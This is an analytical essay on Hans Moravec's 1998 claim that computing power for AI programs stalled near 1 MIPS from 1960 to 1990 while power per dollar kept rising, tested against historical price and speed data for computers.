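# Moravec on computing power from 1960 to 1990: what stalled and what did not

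## The two charts in Moravec's 1998 paper

Between 1960 and 1990, the computing power that a dollar could buy grew thousands of times over. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, held that the computer running a single artificial intelligence (AI) program was nevertheless about as fast in 1990 as in the early 1960s, because the field had spent thirty years moving to cheaper and cheaper machines.

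*When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) argued that AI programs improve about as fast as researchers get access to faster hardware, and that cheap machines would match the brain's computing power in the 2020s. Moravec considered AI's slow progress in its first half-century a poor guide to the future, because the hardware available to the field had barely changed for thirty of those years. He drew two charts for this argument. One shows computing power per dollar climbing from 1900 to the late 1990s, while the other shows the power available to AI programs staying flat from 1960 to 1990.

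The *Journal of Transhumanism* received the paper in December 1997 and published it in its first issue, which Nick Bostrom (1998) announced to a mailing list on 23 March 1998 in *ANNOUNCEMENT*. Bostrom, a philosopher, had founded the journal with David Pearce that year. It was later renamed the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, and the online copy of the paper now appears under that name. The date of the change is uncertain. *Journal History*, from the Journal of Ethics and Emerging Technologies, gives November 2004, but Mark Walker (2001) had announced the new name as editor more than three years earlier, in *Journal of Evolution and Technology*.

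The paper is part of a book Moravec was finishing at the time, *Robot: Mere Machine to Transcendent Mind*, which Oxford University Press published in November 1998, according to a notice in Booklist (1998). Both charts appear in the book's third chapter. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, Robin Hanson (1998) complained that the paper did not anticipate objections as a scholarly article should and seemed more like a chapter for a general audience. Moravec agreed that it was "a popular chapter".

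Both charts measure speed in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second. An instruction is one elementary step of a program; *Robots, After All* (Moravec, 2003) gives the example of adding two ten-digit numbers. The unit is rough, because an instruction on one processor design may do more work than an instruction on another. Anders Sandberg, who commented on the paper alongside Hanson, called this a big problem for comparing very different machines, but thought it mattered less for estimates to the nearest power of ten. Moravec replied that he used MIPS as a convenient common notation and took his figures for recent machines from standard benchmark suites, which usually agreed to better than a factor of two. That reply does not cover the machines of 1960. Still, the dispute here is over whether a quantity grew many thousandfold or not at all, so an error of a factor of two or three would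 not change the answer.

### Power per dollar

The power-per-dollar chart covers about 150 machines from 1900 to 1997, starting with mechanical calculators. For each machine, Moravec plotted how many MIPS $1,000 would buy. The vertical scale is logarithmic, with each major division representing a thousandfold increase, so growth at a constant percentage rate appears as a straight line. The points bend upward from such a line. *Faster than exponential growth in computing power* (Moravec, 1998) explains, in the book's version of the caption, that the bend means the rate of improvement was itself increasing.

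Moravec's figures show growth speeding up. From 1900 to 1940, the speed of calculation rose a thousandfold over hand methods, which is about ten doublings, or one every four years. From 1940 to 1980, the computing available at a given cost rose a millionfold, which is twenty doublings, or one every two years. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, Moravec (2000) put the doubling time for computer power at a given price at 18 months in the 1980s and about a year in the 1990s.

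None of this shows a plateau. Students in a computer architecture class that Richard Wallace taught at New York University supplied the data for 1987 to 1994. Moravec's *Supplemental commentary for ROBOT* links to the underlying numbers, with prices before adjustment for inflation. The rise does not depend on his choice of machines. *Trends in the cost of computing*, by AI Impacts, describes a separate data set in which MIPS per dollar also kept growing, though more slowly in the 1970s and 1980s.

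### Power per program

The vertical axis of the power-per-program chart shows the MIPS of the computers that AI researchers used, without adjusting for their cost. The line rises from about 0.1 MIPS to 1 MIPS by 1960, stays near 1 MIPS until 1990, and then turns sharply upward. Moravec gave 30 MIPS for 1994 and 500 MIPS for 1998. The increase from 1 MIPS in 1990 to 500 in 1998 is about nine doublings in eight years, which supports his statement that power had "doubled yearly" since 1990.

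Moravec called the flat stretch "the big freeze" and rated 1 MIPS as barely the power of an insect's nervous system. The main exception was chess, shown on the chart as a row of knights that climbs well above the line during the decades when it is flat. Computer companies lent chess programmers their best machines for the publicity. The other exceptions he named were oil exploration and intelligence gathering, where the returns were high enough to pay for the largest computers.

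Moravec wrote that from 1960 to 1990 "general computer power grew a hundred thousand fold", while the power available to AI programs "barely budged from 1 MIPS". He did not specify in that sentence that "general computer power" meant power per dollar, but it probably did, judging by the arithmetic. Doubling every two years from 1960 to 1980 gives a factor of about 1,000, and doubling every 18 months from 1980 to 1990 gives another factor of about 100, which together make his hundred thousand.

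In the 2000 article, Moravec wrote that the jump in robots' computing power after 1990 needed explaining because the cost-effectiveness of computing "rose steadily all those decades". Three years later he called the jump "odd" for the same reason. It would not have been odd if power per dollar had also stalled until 1990, as power per program had.

### How the quantities fit together

A single identity connects the charts:

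power per program = power per dollar × spending per program

Spending per program here means the price of the computer that runs one AI program. The identity is true by definition, so if power per dollar doubles while the computer's price halves, the program runs exactly as fast as before.

In *Power and Presence*, a web preview of the book's third chapter, Moravec (1998) described how AI researchers moved to cheaper machines as their funding shrank. In the mid-1960s, when military money was flowing after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, they had access to $10 million supercomputers. They had $1 million machines in the 1970s, $100,000 minicomputers in the early 1980s, and $10,000 workstations in the late 1980s. The journal paper adds that in 1990 a low-end personal computer delivered 1 MIPS for $1,000. The following figures hold power per program at 1 MIPS throughout, as Moravec's chart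 does to a good approximation.

| Period | Spending per program | Power per program | Power per dollar (MIPS per $1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960s | $10,000,000 | 1 MIPS | 0.0001 |
| 1970s | $1,000,000 | 1 MIPS | 0.001 |
| Early 1980s | $100,000 | 1 MIPS | 0.01 |
| Late 1980s | $10,000 | 1 MIPS | 0.1 |
| 1990 | $1,000 | 1 MIPS | 1 |

Power per dollar, in the last column, rises ten-thousandfold. That is a little over 13 doublings, or one about every 1.9 years over the 25 years from 1965 to 1990. Power per program stays constant. On logarithmic charts, the slope of the AI line is the slope of the power-per-dollar curve plus the slope of spending. Here spending falls as steeply as power per dollar rises, so the AI line is level.

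The table assumes 1 MIPS at every price, so it cannot prove that AI programs really were held to that speed, but it does show that Moravec's statements roughly agree with one another. The doubling times he gave for power per dollar imply growth of about 18,000 times between 1965 and 1990, against 10,000 times from the table's prices. The least certain of these prices is the highest, $10 million. In the journal paper, Moravec wrote that AI money in the 1960s no longer paid for supercomputers but for medium-scale machines costing "a few million dollars". Starting from $3 million instead cuts the growth to 3,000 times and lengthens the doubling time to about 2.2 years, which is still far from a stall. If the prices are not adjusted for inflation, the early machines were more expensive in real terms than they look, and power per dollar rose more steeply than the table shows.

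Moravec gave two reasons for the fall in spending per program. In the web preview, he emphasized that the available funds shrank as fast as computing got cheaper. In the captions, he also emphasized that AI laboratories had more and more computers, so their spending went into more machines instead of faster ones. He called this "dilution". A researcher who had used a time-shared mainframe in 1970 might have a workstation to himself by 1987, at about the same speed. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalled using million-dollar computers in his laboratory work in the 1970s and getting equivalent power for tens of thousands of dollars by the mid-1980s.

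After 1990, laboratories stopped moving to cheaper machines. A personal computer was already cheap enough for anyone with a research budget, and, as Moravec put it, there was "no need to go any lower". Laboratories began using hardware improvements to get more speed instead of lower prices. Because spending per program stayed roughly constant, power per program grew at about the same rate as power per dollar. In Moravec's account, the takeoff of the 1990s therefore needed no break in the hardware trend, although the trend did quicken somewhat.

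### Where a reader could confuse the charts

No source shows where the mistaken claim that computing power per dollar stalled came from, but a hurried reader could misread Moravec's own text in several places.

The charts look alike. In the web preview their headings are "Computer power: 1900-1997" and "AI Computer power: 1900-1997". Both concern computer speed over the same years, with MIPS on the vertical axis. In the power-per-dollar chart, price is part of the quantity on that axis, while in the power-per-program chart it appears only in the caption, where Moravec used the falling price of AI computers to explain why the line is flat. Someone who remembers a flat line, the years 1960 to 1990 and a caption about cost could easily combine them into the wrong claim.

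The journal's caption to the power-per-program chart makes this worse because some words are missing. It says the cost of AI computers declined "as their numbers dilution absorbed computer-efficiency gains". In the web preview, which has the complete wording, the numbers "increased greatly" and a new sentence begins with "The dilution". The caption to *The big freeze*, the book's version of the chart (Moravec, 1998), is also intact and adds that funding decreased. The complete wording makes it clear that computing became more efficient and AI laboratories used the gain to own more machines. Without the missing words, a reader may conclude that the "absorbed" gains never reached the market at all.

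Readers can understand the big freeze despite the damaged caption. In his essay *Reflections on 2025*, the AI evaluation researcher Samuel Albanie (2025) correctly says that researchers were stuck at about 1 MIPS, but not because hardware had stagnated.

The web preview also contains a slip on the point at issue. Introducing his list of prices, Moravec wrote that "computer power per dollar fell rapidly during this period" and that the money available fell just as fast. He must have meant that the cost of computing power fell rapidly. Taken literally, the sentence makes a stronger claim than a stall, that power per dollar declined, but the chart directly above it rises through the whole period. The identity also rules out the literal reading: if power per dollar and spending had both fallen steeply, AI programs would have ended the 1980s with a minute fraction of the power they started with,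 instead of the same 1 MIPS. Once corrected, the sentence agrees with both charts and with the prices that follow it.

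## Computing power per dollar from 1960 to 1990

The easiest way to check whether a dollar came to buy more computing is to follow the price of one machine, because its speed stays the same. Digital Equipment Corporation's VAX-11/780 was a large minicomputer that the industry later adopted as its standard for 1 MIPS. *CPU Price Performance 1944-2003*, McCallum's long table of machine prices and speeds, lists it at $500,000 in 1979, $184,000 in 1983 and $145,000 in 1985. Its price fell by 71% in six years, while prices in general were rising. The configurations may have differed a little, and manufacturers discount an old model when better ones arrive. But doubts about MIPS as a unit do not affect the result, because it does not depend on comparing two designs.

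One machine over six years is a small test. Covering all three decades means comparing computers that had very little in common.

### Comparing machines from different decades

Computers from 1960 and 1990 differ in the length of the numbers they handle, the size of their memories and the range of their instructions. Moravec dealt with this by defining power as the amount of information a machine delivers per second. Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, sets out the formula:

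power = [6 + log₂(memory) + word length ÷ 2] ÷ [(7 × add time + multiply time) ÷ 8]

Word length is the number of binary digits the machine handles at once. The first bracket estimates how much information an operation involves. The second is the average time per operation, assuming seven additions for every multiplication. Memory counts only through its logarithm, so with 32-bit words and a memory of 2¹⁶, doubling the memory raises the first bracket from 38 to 39, a gain of less than 3%. Halving the addition and multiplication times doubles the power. The formula is useful because its inputs are still available for virtually every computer since 1940, but it ignores most of what a modern machine does, including input and output.

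Kenneth Knight of the RAND Corporation, who published his measurements in the 1960s, did count input and output. His index, as Nordhaus gives it, is:

power = 10⁶ × (word length − 7) × memory ÷ (calculation time + input-output time)

The extra term matters for an office computer that mainly read punched cards, since a faster processor would mostly have waited for the next card. Knight also calibrated his index to the actual performance of different machines. Shape of Code's *Cost/performance analysis of 1944-1967 computers*, a reanalysis of his data, counts 225 computers up to 1963 and 63 more up to 1967. For each one, Knight used about 30 characteristics to calculate the speed of a representative scientific or commercial operation. MIPS came into general use only in the 1980s, so MIPS figures for most machines of the 1960s are later conversions.

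In its simplest form, MIPS is the processor's clock rate, in millions of cycles per second, divided by the number of cycles an instruction takes. In remarks published alongside Hanson's comments, Sandberg questioned the unit because it is sensitive to the benchmark and to the processor's architecture. Some designs have 200 to 400 different instructions and others only 30 to 50. A machine with the smaller set may need to run more instructions to finish the same job, so it can score more MIPS without being any faster.

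Later ratings mostly avoid this problem because they are based on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, instead of instruction counts. A machine that completes a benchmark ten times as fast as the VAX-11/780 rates about 10 MIPS, however many instructions it uses. Moravec converted benchmark scores in a similar way, counting one point on the 1992 SPEC suite as 1 MIPS and one point on the 1995 suite as 40 MIPS.

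Benchmark suites that give similar speeds for a machine can still give different growth rates. For 1992 to 2002, Nordhaus found that performance per dollar grew 52% a year on a benchmark for personal computers and 62% on his own index. Over thirty years, a gap of ten points a year would compound to a factor of twenty. That is much more than the factor of two by which, according to Moravec, suites usually differ at most, but it is still small compared with the growth in computing power per dollar from 1960 to 1990.

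Nordhaus also checked whether errors had built up along his chain of measures, which runs from hand arithmetic to modern benchmarks. A colleague timed 100 billion multiplications and a trillion additions on a 1.7 GHz Dell. Moravec's formula converts those timings to a speed 470 billion times that of a person calculating by hand, compared with 410 billion in the chained index. The check showed no serious accumulated error, though it covered only addition and multiplication.

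### The fall in price, decade by decade

Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, assembled prices and speeds for 253 computing devices. He set manual calculation at one unit of power, which puts the VAX-11/780 at about 150 million units. He measured price as the cost of using a machine rather than buying it. He assumed 10% a year for interest, another 10% for depreciation and 2,000 hours of use a year, added estimates of operating costs, and adjusted for general inflation.

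He then regressed the logarithm of the price of computing power on the year, using 235 observations and allowing the slope to change in 1945 and every ten years after that. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, extended the work to 2022 with the same technique. The slopes are logarithmic rates, which can be added from year to year. A logarithmic decline of 69% halves the price.

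| Years | Yearly decline in price (logarithmic) | Time for the price to halve | Total fall over these years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960–65 | 42.5% | 1.6 years | 8 times |
| 1965–75 | 36.3% | 1.9 years | 38 times |
| 1975–85 | 21.6% | 3.2 years | 9 times |
| 1985–90 | 74.3% | 0.9 years | 41 times |

The first and last rows apply the rates Nordhaus estimated for 1955–65 and 1985–95. He did not publish a total for 1960 to 1990, but summing his rates over that period gives 11.6, which corresponds to a fall in cost by a factor of about 110,000. Moravec had estimated that general computer power grew 100,000-fold over the same years.

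Moravec's and Nordhaus's figures agree more closely than the data justify. Nordhaus adjusted for inflation, and Moravec did not say whether he did. Prices in the United States rose roughly fourfold between 1960 and 1990, so in current dollars Nordhaus's rates imply that the price of computing power fell by a factor closer to 30,000. With or without the adjustment for inflation, the fall is too large for a stall. The inflation-adjusted price had already fallen by a factor of about 2,700 by 1985, so this conclusion does not depend on the very fast years that followed. Even if mismatched benchmarks overstated the gain by ten points in each of the thirty years, computing power per dollar would still have risen by a factor of more than 5,000.

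The US government's price index for computers fell more slowly, by roughly 20% a year after inflation from 1969 to 2004. Nordhaus thought the gap arose partly because the index was based on component prices instead of performance, and partly because computers had come to do much more than compute.

### The slowdown of the 1970s

Between 1975 and 1985, the price of computing power fell at about half the rate of 1955–65. Nordhaus called the 1970s the only slow period since the war "(only 22 percent per year!)". Even at that rate, a fixed sum bought nearly nine times as much computing after ten years.

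The timing of the slowdown is less clear. The regression places it in 1975–85, but a comparison of the typical machine in each decade shows growth slowing earlier, in the 1960s and 1970s. AI Impacts reports that in a 2001 version of the study, growth was below 30% a year in both decades and about 80% a year from 1980. Nordhaus wrote that he could not resolve the timing or the cause. The evidence for a break in 1975 is also fairly weak, with a t-statistic of 1.9, just short of the usual threshold for significance. The evidence for the acceleration in 1985 is much stronger, with a t-statistic of 6.3.

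Sandberg found a similar pattern ten years after his exchange with Moravec. In a 2008 roadmap for emulating brains in software, published by Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, he and Bostrom used McCallum's data to forecast when the hardware would be ready. MIPS per inflation-adjusted dollar rose tenfold every 5.6 years over the whole period. In their fits to twenty-year stretches, a tenfold gain took about 4.4 years at first, 8.7 years in the 1970s and 1980s, and 3.5 years after that. Even at the slowest of these rates, power per dollar grows about 200-fold in twenty years.

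Sandberg and Bostrom suggested that the slowdown was "perhaps" due to cheap home computers with less powerful processors. McCallum's prices make this doubtful, at least in its simplest form. The Apple II, listed under 1978, cost $1,445 and ran at an estimated 0.023 MIPS, or 0.016 MIPS per $1,000. That was eight times what the VAX-11/780 offered a year later, so the Apple would have raised average power per dollar despite its slow processor. Home computers could still have flattened the trend by arriving early, because a few unusually cheap machines near the start of a period make later growth look slower. The Altair 8800, a kit that sold for $395 in 1975, gave 0.07 MIPS per $1,000 by a similar estimate, while IBM's PC/XT of 1983 gave only 0.05.

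### Cheaper machines instead of faster ones

For a while, prices improved more than speed across the computer market, as they did in the AI laboratories Moravec describes. Between the 1970s and the 1980s, the power of Nordhaus's median machine doubled, growing by only 7.9% a year, while the cost of a unit of power fell more than twelvefold, or 28.8% a year. Median memory halved. The 1980s median was 150 million units of power, the same as one VAX-11/780. This equals 1 MIPS, the level of Moravec's flat line for AI.

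These medians are fragile because each depends on which machines are in the sample and isn't weighted by units sold. A few more mainframes in the 1980s list would have raised that decade's median. The exact match with the VAX may mean only that the middle machine in the list was a VAX.

The pattern also does not go back to 1960. On the same scale, the median machine ran at about 0.02 MIPS in the 1960s and about 0.5 MIPS in the 1970s. The typical computer therefore became about fifty times faster between the 1960s and the 1980s, mostly in the first half of that span. If AI programs stayed near 1 MIPS for all thirty years, their computing power did not simply track that of the typical computer.

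The gain in computing power per dollar depended heavily on the size of the machine. McCallum lists the CDC 1604 of 1960, one of the better buys of its year, at $1.23 million and 0.034 MIPS. The Dell 425E, a personal computer of 1990, cost $7,899 and ran at 8.7 MIPS. It delivered about 39,000 times as much power per dollar as the CDC 1604 in current dollars, reasonably close to what Nordhaus's rates imply. But the IBM ES/9000 Model 260, a 1990 mainframe that cost $1.125 million and ran at 17 MIPS, delivered only about 540 times as much power per dollar as the CDC 1604.

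In the 1960s, large machines generally delivered more computing power per dollar than small ones. Grosch's law, a rule of thumb, held that a computer's performance rose as the square of its cost, and Shape of Code reports that Knight's data for 1950 to 1961 gave exponents close to two. In McCallum's list, a $1.6 million IBM 360/65 from 1965 delivered about nine times as much power per dollar as an $18,000 PDP-8 minicomputer. By 1990 the small machines were ahead. Sandberg and Bostrom likewise found that the cheapest class of computers improved fastest. Switching to a smaller computer would often have been a bad bargain in 1965, but by the late 1980s buyers needed to switch to get the full benefit of the growth in power per dollar.

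### How independent the price series are

Several of these series share data, so their agreement is only weak confirmation of the figures. According to AI Impacts, much of the data in Nordhaus's 2001 version came from Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children*. Koh and Magee's series also came largely from Moravec. McCallum's data does not appear to draw directly on Moravec, although AI Impacts suspected that the compilers had used similar sources.

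For computers built after 1945, the 2007 study by Nordhaus relied mainly on US Army technical manuals, Knight's estimates and McCallum's table. That makes it less dependent on Moravec, but it shares a source with Sandberg and Bostrom, who also used McCallum's table. McCallum took most of his speeds for the early 1960s from Knight, so the evidence for the start of the period depends heavily on Knight's estimates.

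Knight published decades before Moravec's paper and had no stake in its argument about AI. His prices are harder to verify than his speeds because, as Shape of Code points out, he did not explain where he got his figures for how many seconds of computer time a dollar would rent. Customers may also have paid less than the quoted rates, since rental vendors could be flexible. But no plausible discount is large enough to support the claim that power per dollar stalled. The CDC 1604 would have had to sell for about $31 to match the power per dollar of the Dell of 1990.

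## Whether AI programs were held to 1 MIPS

Moravec named seven computers in support of his flat line, from an IBM machine of the 1950s to a workstation of the mid-1980s, and rated them all at roughly 1 MIPS. His figures for the later machines are fairly accurate, but his figures for the early ones are much too high. The power available to an AI program therefore did rise between 1960 and 1990, though far less than power per dollar.

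### From the IBM 704 to the Sun-3

In Moravec's account, the few AI centers of the 1950s had the largest computers of the day because the field promised so much to defense, commerce and government. A common one was the IBM 704, which "provided a good fraction of a ...". The first reasoning and translation programs had disappointed their backers by 1960, but the US government kept up moderate support because it did not want to risk another surprise like Sputnik. That support paid for mid-sized machines such as Digital Equipment's PDP-1 and PDP-6, which he also put at a good fraction of a MIPS.

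Military research money fell sharply at the end of the Vietnam War, and laboratories turned to small grants from science agencies and industry. For almost all of the 1970s they used the PDP-10, which ran at just under 1 MIPS. Late in the decade Digital gave the Stanford AI Laboratory a faster model, the 1.5 MIPS KL-10, because the laboratory had contributed to its design. Funding improved somewhat in the early 1980s, but there were now more research groups. Many of them bought a VAX, which Moravec put at 1 MIPS and $100,000. By the middle of the decade individual researchers had workstations such as the Sun-3, at about 1 MIPS and $10,000. In Moravec's account, shrinking budgets therefore explain why programs stayed near 1 MIPS in the 1970s better than they explain the 1980s, when more people shared a growing budget.

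McCallum's table rates most of these machines independently, on a scale where the VAX-11/780 is 1 MIPS. It also gives addition times for the two oldest, which allows a second check.

| Machine | Year | Moravec's speed | McCallum's speed | Additions per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM 704 | 1956 | "a good fraction of a MIPS" | 0.006 MIPS | 42,000 |
| PDP-1 | 1960 | "a good fraction of a MIPS" | 0.003 MIPS | 100,000 |
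| PDP-10 (KA10 processor) | 1968 | just under 1 MIPS | 0.20 MIPS | |
| PDP-10 (KI10 processor) | 1972 | just under 1 MIPS | 0.60 MIPS | |
| PDP-10 (KL10 processor) | 1975 | 1.5 MIPS | 1.47 MIPS | |
| VAX-11/780 | 1979 | 1 MIPS | 1.00 MIPS | |

The IBM 704 took 24 microseconds to add two numbers, so it could do about 0.04 million additions a second. McCallum's rating, which comes from Knight, is lower. Knight's index probably understates the 704's speed for AI, because it counts input and output. It also rates the IBM 7090 of 1959 as ten times as fast as the 704, although by the same table the 7090 added only twice as fast. For a program that mostly computed, the right figure is between 0.006 and 0.04 MIPS, a small fraction of 1 MIPS.

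Moravec's line starts at 1 MIPS in 1960, a speed AI researchers could not have had at any price because no computer then ran that fast. The fastest machine before 1964 in McCallum's list is IBM's Stretch of 1961, which cost $10.9 million and ran at 0.48 MIPS. The first on the list to pass 1 MIPS is the CDC 6600 of 1964.

The power available to an AI program rose at least 24-fold from the IBM 704 to the VAX, and nearly 160-fold on McCallum's rating. Measured from the PDP-1, the increase was between 10-fold and about 320-fold. The price of the machine fell about 170-fold, from $1.7 million for the 704 to $10,000 for a Sun-3. On McCallum's ratings, AI laboratories got about seven doublings of power per dollar through lower prices and another seven through higher speed. Moravec's flat line implies that the whole gain came from lower prices.

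Most of the rise in speed came before 1975. The PDP-10 of 1968 ran at 0.2 MIPS, and the KL-10 was about seven times faster. John McCarthy, who directed the Stanford laboratory, estimated in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976) that a 160,000-second image-processing job should take 32,000 seconds on the KL-10, a factor of five. Edward Lias's operation counts from 1980, which McCallum also lists, give the same factor between the KL-10 and the original PDP-10. Stanford's researchers therefore probably worked at 0.2 or 0.3 MIPS for most of the 1970s.

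After 1975 the line is flat for about ten years. The VAX was no faster than the KL-10, and in 1983 $100,000 was not quite enough to buy the model that defined 1 MIPS. It could buy the smaller VAX-11/750, which ran at 0.65 MIPS and cost $84,900. A reader who had worked in the group behind the algebra program MACSYMA described the same period in a comment on The Shape of Code's *Relative performance of computers from the 1950s/60s/70s*. The reader wrote that the decade from the KL-10 to the Motorola 68020, the processor in the Sun-3, was a matter of "getting things cheaper, not faster", and that workstations with the 68020 were "back to KL-10 levels" for programs in Lisp, the main language of AI research. This is one person's recollection, but it agrees with the ratings.

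The ratings don't account for machines being shared. A KL-10 divided its speed among everyone logged in, and the MACSYMA programmer had the whole machine only on nights, weekends and holidays. A workstation with the same rating gave one person its full speed all day, so programs could get more computing done in the 1980s even on machines that were no faster.

The flat stretch also ended before 1990. Moravec wrote that widely available computers reached 10 MIPS "at the close of the 1980s". By 1986 Hewlett-Packard sold a 4.25 MIPS minicomputer for $81,500, less than many groups had paid for a VAX. The line stays at 1 MIPS until 1990 only because Moravec chose a $1,000 personal computer to represent that year. For about the price of a Sun-3, a researcher could have bought the Dell of 1990, which ran at nearly 9 MIPS. Doubling yearly from 1 MIPS in 1990, Moravec's line would reach 4 MIPS in 1992,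 but the Sparc-2 workstation on his desk that year ran at 20 MIPS.

### The belief that small machines were enough

Besides money, Moravec blamed habit and a lingering opinion that the early machines should have been enough. In his reply to Hanson, he called this a minor reason and traced it to McCarthy and others, who passed it on to generations of students, especially those working on abstract reasoning.

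McCarthy's comments of 1976 support this only in part. He was responding to Moravec's essay of that year. *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (Moravec, 1976) proposed a million-fold increase in processing power. McCarthy doubted its conclusions and thought that "present computers well enough programmed" could reach human-level intelligence and perhaps human-level vision. But he granted that the shortest path to AI might well include Moravec's million-fold increase, and he saw no guarantee that existing ideas would be adequate even with a billion times the power. He thought the field was short of ideas, and Moravec later recalled his joke that it needed "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins".

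Moravec had come to the opposite view through his work on stereoscopic vision, because the PDP-10 was far too slow to keep up with the camera. With a director who thought as McCarthy did, the laboratory might not have fought hard for faster computers. But it did not turn them down, and McCarthy was already working out what the KL-10 would do for vision.

### Whose computer counts

The machines in the table are the ones that ordinary AI researchers used. In March 1998 Hanson asked whether those were the right ones to look at. If progress depends on the median researcher's computer, a funder could speed it up greatly by giving supercomputers to a few researchers and firing the rest, and Hanson asked whether Moravec would endorse that. If progress depends instead on the fastest computer that any AI researcher can use, typical machines are irrelevant, and Moravec needed evidence of how fast that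 computer was between 1960 and 1990. Hanson believed that AI researchers had used Connection Machines, computers with thousands of small processors working in parallel, before 1990.

Moravec replied that AI had never had enough money for a supercomputer. Only a handful existed, and most were at nuclear weapons design laboratories or at the National Security Agency, which used them to break codes. His own price list conflicts with this for the mid-1960s, but not for the later decades, when supercomputers were far faster than the machines in AI laboratories. McCallum lists the CDC 7600 of 1969 at 14 MIPS and, under 1978, the Cray-1 at 86 MIPS and $8 million.

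A handful of AI laboratories, including SRI in California, had received the CM-2, a version of the Connection Machine, with 4,096 processors. Moravec tried to run one of his robot programs on a CM-2 of that size during a sabbatical in 1992 at Thinking Machines, its manufacturer. The program combined sensor readings into a map of the robot's surroundings, which required lining up two separate grids repeatedly. The processors communicated slowly, and he never got more than about 40 MIPS in half a dozen attempts. Two Sparc-2s would have done as well, for less money and with less trouble. He wrote that other users found the same, and that the CM-2s in AI laboratories "got very little use".

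But Moravec ran his test two years after the period in dispute. In 1992, 40 MIPS was twice the speed of his desktop computer, but in the late 1980s it would have been about forty times the speed of a Sun-3. His best answer is that special-purpose hardware usually took five years or so to become usable for real work, by which time ordinary computers offered the same power more cheaply. That is plausible for a program as awkward as his, but less convincing for calculations that fit naturally onto a grid of processors, such as simple image processing, which repeats one operation at every point of a picture. Moravec himself said the CM-2 was very good at calculations of this kind.

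As for firing most of the researchers, Moravec estimated that moving all the equipment to 1% of the sites would have made individual computers 100 times more powerful, equal to about seven years of hardware progress. But he thought the political fallout would probably have cut funding by 90%. Hanson pointed out that by Moravec's logic the plan would still have helped, because a tenth of the money spent on a hundredth of the people leaves each of them with ten times as much.

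Moravec then sketched a model in which a thousand researchers with ordinary computers reach human-level AI in year 20, when those computers become fast enough. Ten researchers, each with a supercomputer costing $10 million a year, have enough computing power by year 14, but he doubted that so few people could get through the necessary trial and error by then.

This commits Moravec to a claim about median computing power, or something close to it. In his account, computing power determines how fast AI progresses only if many people can experiment with it. A few fast machines before 1990 would not refute that claim, but they would refute his paper's broader claim that the power available to AI programs in general stayed near 1 MIPS.

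### Faster machines before 1990

Moravec acknowledged that chess programs ran on much faster computers, but other AI programs also had more than 1 MIPS. In his own paper, he gives a figure of about 10 MIPS for "early self-driving vans", some of which were on the road in the 1980s. He also told Hanson that he had run learning programs on a few dozen workstations at once, for weeks at a time over holidays, and that many others had done the same. He gave no dates, but even at 1 MIPS each, a few dozen workstations would give one program a few dozen MIPS.

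The largest attempt to give AI more computing power was Strategic Computing, which the US Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, ran from 1983 to 1993. *ARPA and SCI*, a review of Alex Roland and Philip Shiman's history of the program, describes its support for the Connection Machine, the Butterfly parallel computer from the firm BBN and several university designs. The planners wanted a billion floating-point operations per second by 1992. They also wanted expert systems, which reason from hand-written rules, to grow from about 2,000 rules to 30,000, and to apply 12,000 rules a second instead of 50 to 100.

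The parallel computers arrived, but the expert systems did not scale up to use them, because the number of combinations to consider grew too fast and nobody found a practical way to write down so much human knowledge. By the late 1980s, some AI groups had access to hardware well beyond 1 MIPS. It is harder to establish how much of that speed their programs used, and Moravec's 40 MIPS figure shows the risk of inferring it from the specifications.

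Moravec's clearest figure for speech recognition, another of the program's concerns, comes from 1992, just after the freeze. That year Raj Reddy's group at Carnegie Mellon demonstrated Sphinx II, which understood a vocabulary of several thousand words from any English speaker. It ran on a 15 MIPS workstation with another 100 MIPS of signal-processing circuitry, together nearly thirty times the figure on Moravec's line for that year.

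### Computation used for training

The record is longer for neural networks and other programs that learn from data. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) estimates how many arithmetic operations it took to train notable systems from 1952 onward. Its data set has since grown into the research institute Epoch AI's database of more than 3,500 models. Until 2010, training computation doubled every 21.3 months (95% confidence interval 17 to 29 months). Over thirty years, that makes about 17 doublings, or growth of about 120,000 times. This is close to the growth in power per dollar, which at first sight rules out a freeze.

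Training computation is speed multiplied by running time, so running the same computer a thousand times longer increases training computation a thousandfold. McCarthy made use of this in 1976. The image-processing job he described would take about 44 hours, and Moravec had already used several times that much computer time.

The trend line of Sevilla and colleagues passes through roughly 700,000 operations in 1960 and 80 billion in 1990. At a million operations per second, the 1960 run would take less than a second and the 1990 run about 22 hours. Real machines did floating-point arithmetic more slowly. McCallum lists the VAX-11/780 at 0.14 million floating-point operations per second on a standard benchmark, and at that speed the 1990 run would take about a week. A researcher with their own workstation could wait that long. The trend is therefore equally compatible with a constant speed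 of 1 MIPS and with the rise that McCallum's ratings show.

The data are also sparse. Sevilla and colleagues fitted their line to 19 systems from 1952 to 2010, so fewer than 19 date from the thirty years of the freeze. Errors in single estimates matter less than this scarcity, because Epoch AI considers its most speculative entries accurate to within a factor of 30, which is about five doublings out of 17. The figures cover only the final training run, not earlier attempts. Most AI programs of those decades are missing because programmers wrote the rules by hand and there was no training to measure.

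## How the stall supported Moravec's forecasts

By 1998, after about half a century of AI research, machines had, in Moravec's words, "barely matched insect mentality". Many AI veterans thought that human-level machines were centuries away. Moravec expected the hardware for them within about thirty years, and part of his case was that the computing power available to AI programs had stalled from 1960 to 1990.

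### The argument step by step

Moravec's argument has four steps:

1. AI programs improve about as fast as power per program grows.
2. Power per program stayed near 1 MIPS from 1960 to 1990.
3. Slow progress in those years is therefore no evidence against fast progress once power grows.
4. Human-equivalent power will cost about $1,000 in the 2020s.

The flat line supports only the second step. Moravec got the date from the rising curve of power per dollar. If power per dollar had stalled for thirty years, as in the mistaken version of his claim, he would have had no steady trend to extend and little reason to expect cheap, powerful machines by the 2020s.

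Moravec's argument can still hold despite the errors in his early speed ratings. Even if the computing power available to AI programs rose from 0.006 MIPS to 1 MIPS, they ended up with only a hundred-millionth of the power he estimated for the brain. His argument depends more on how little power they had than on whether it stayed constant. But if performance follows computing power, that rise should have brought some progress, so his statement that AI "marked time" is too strong.

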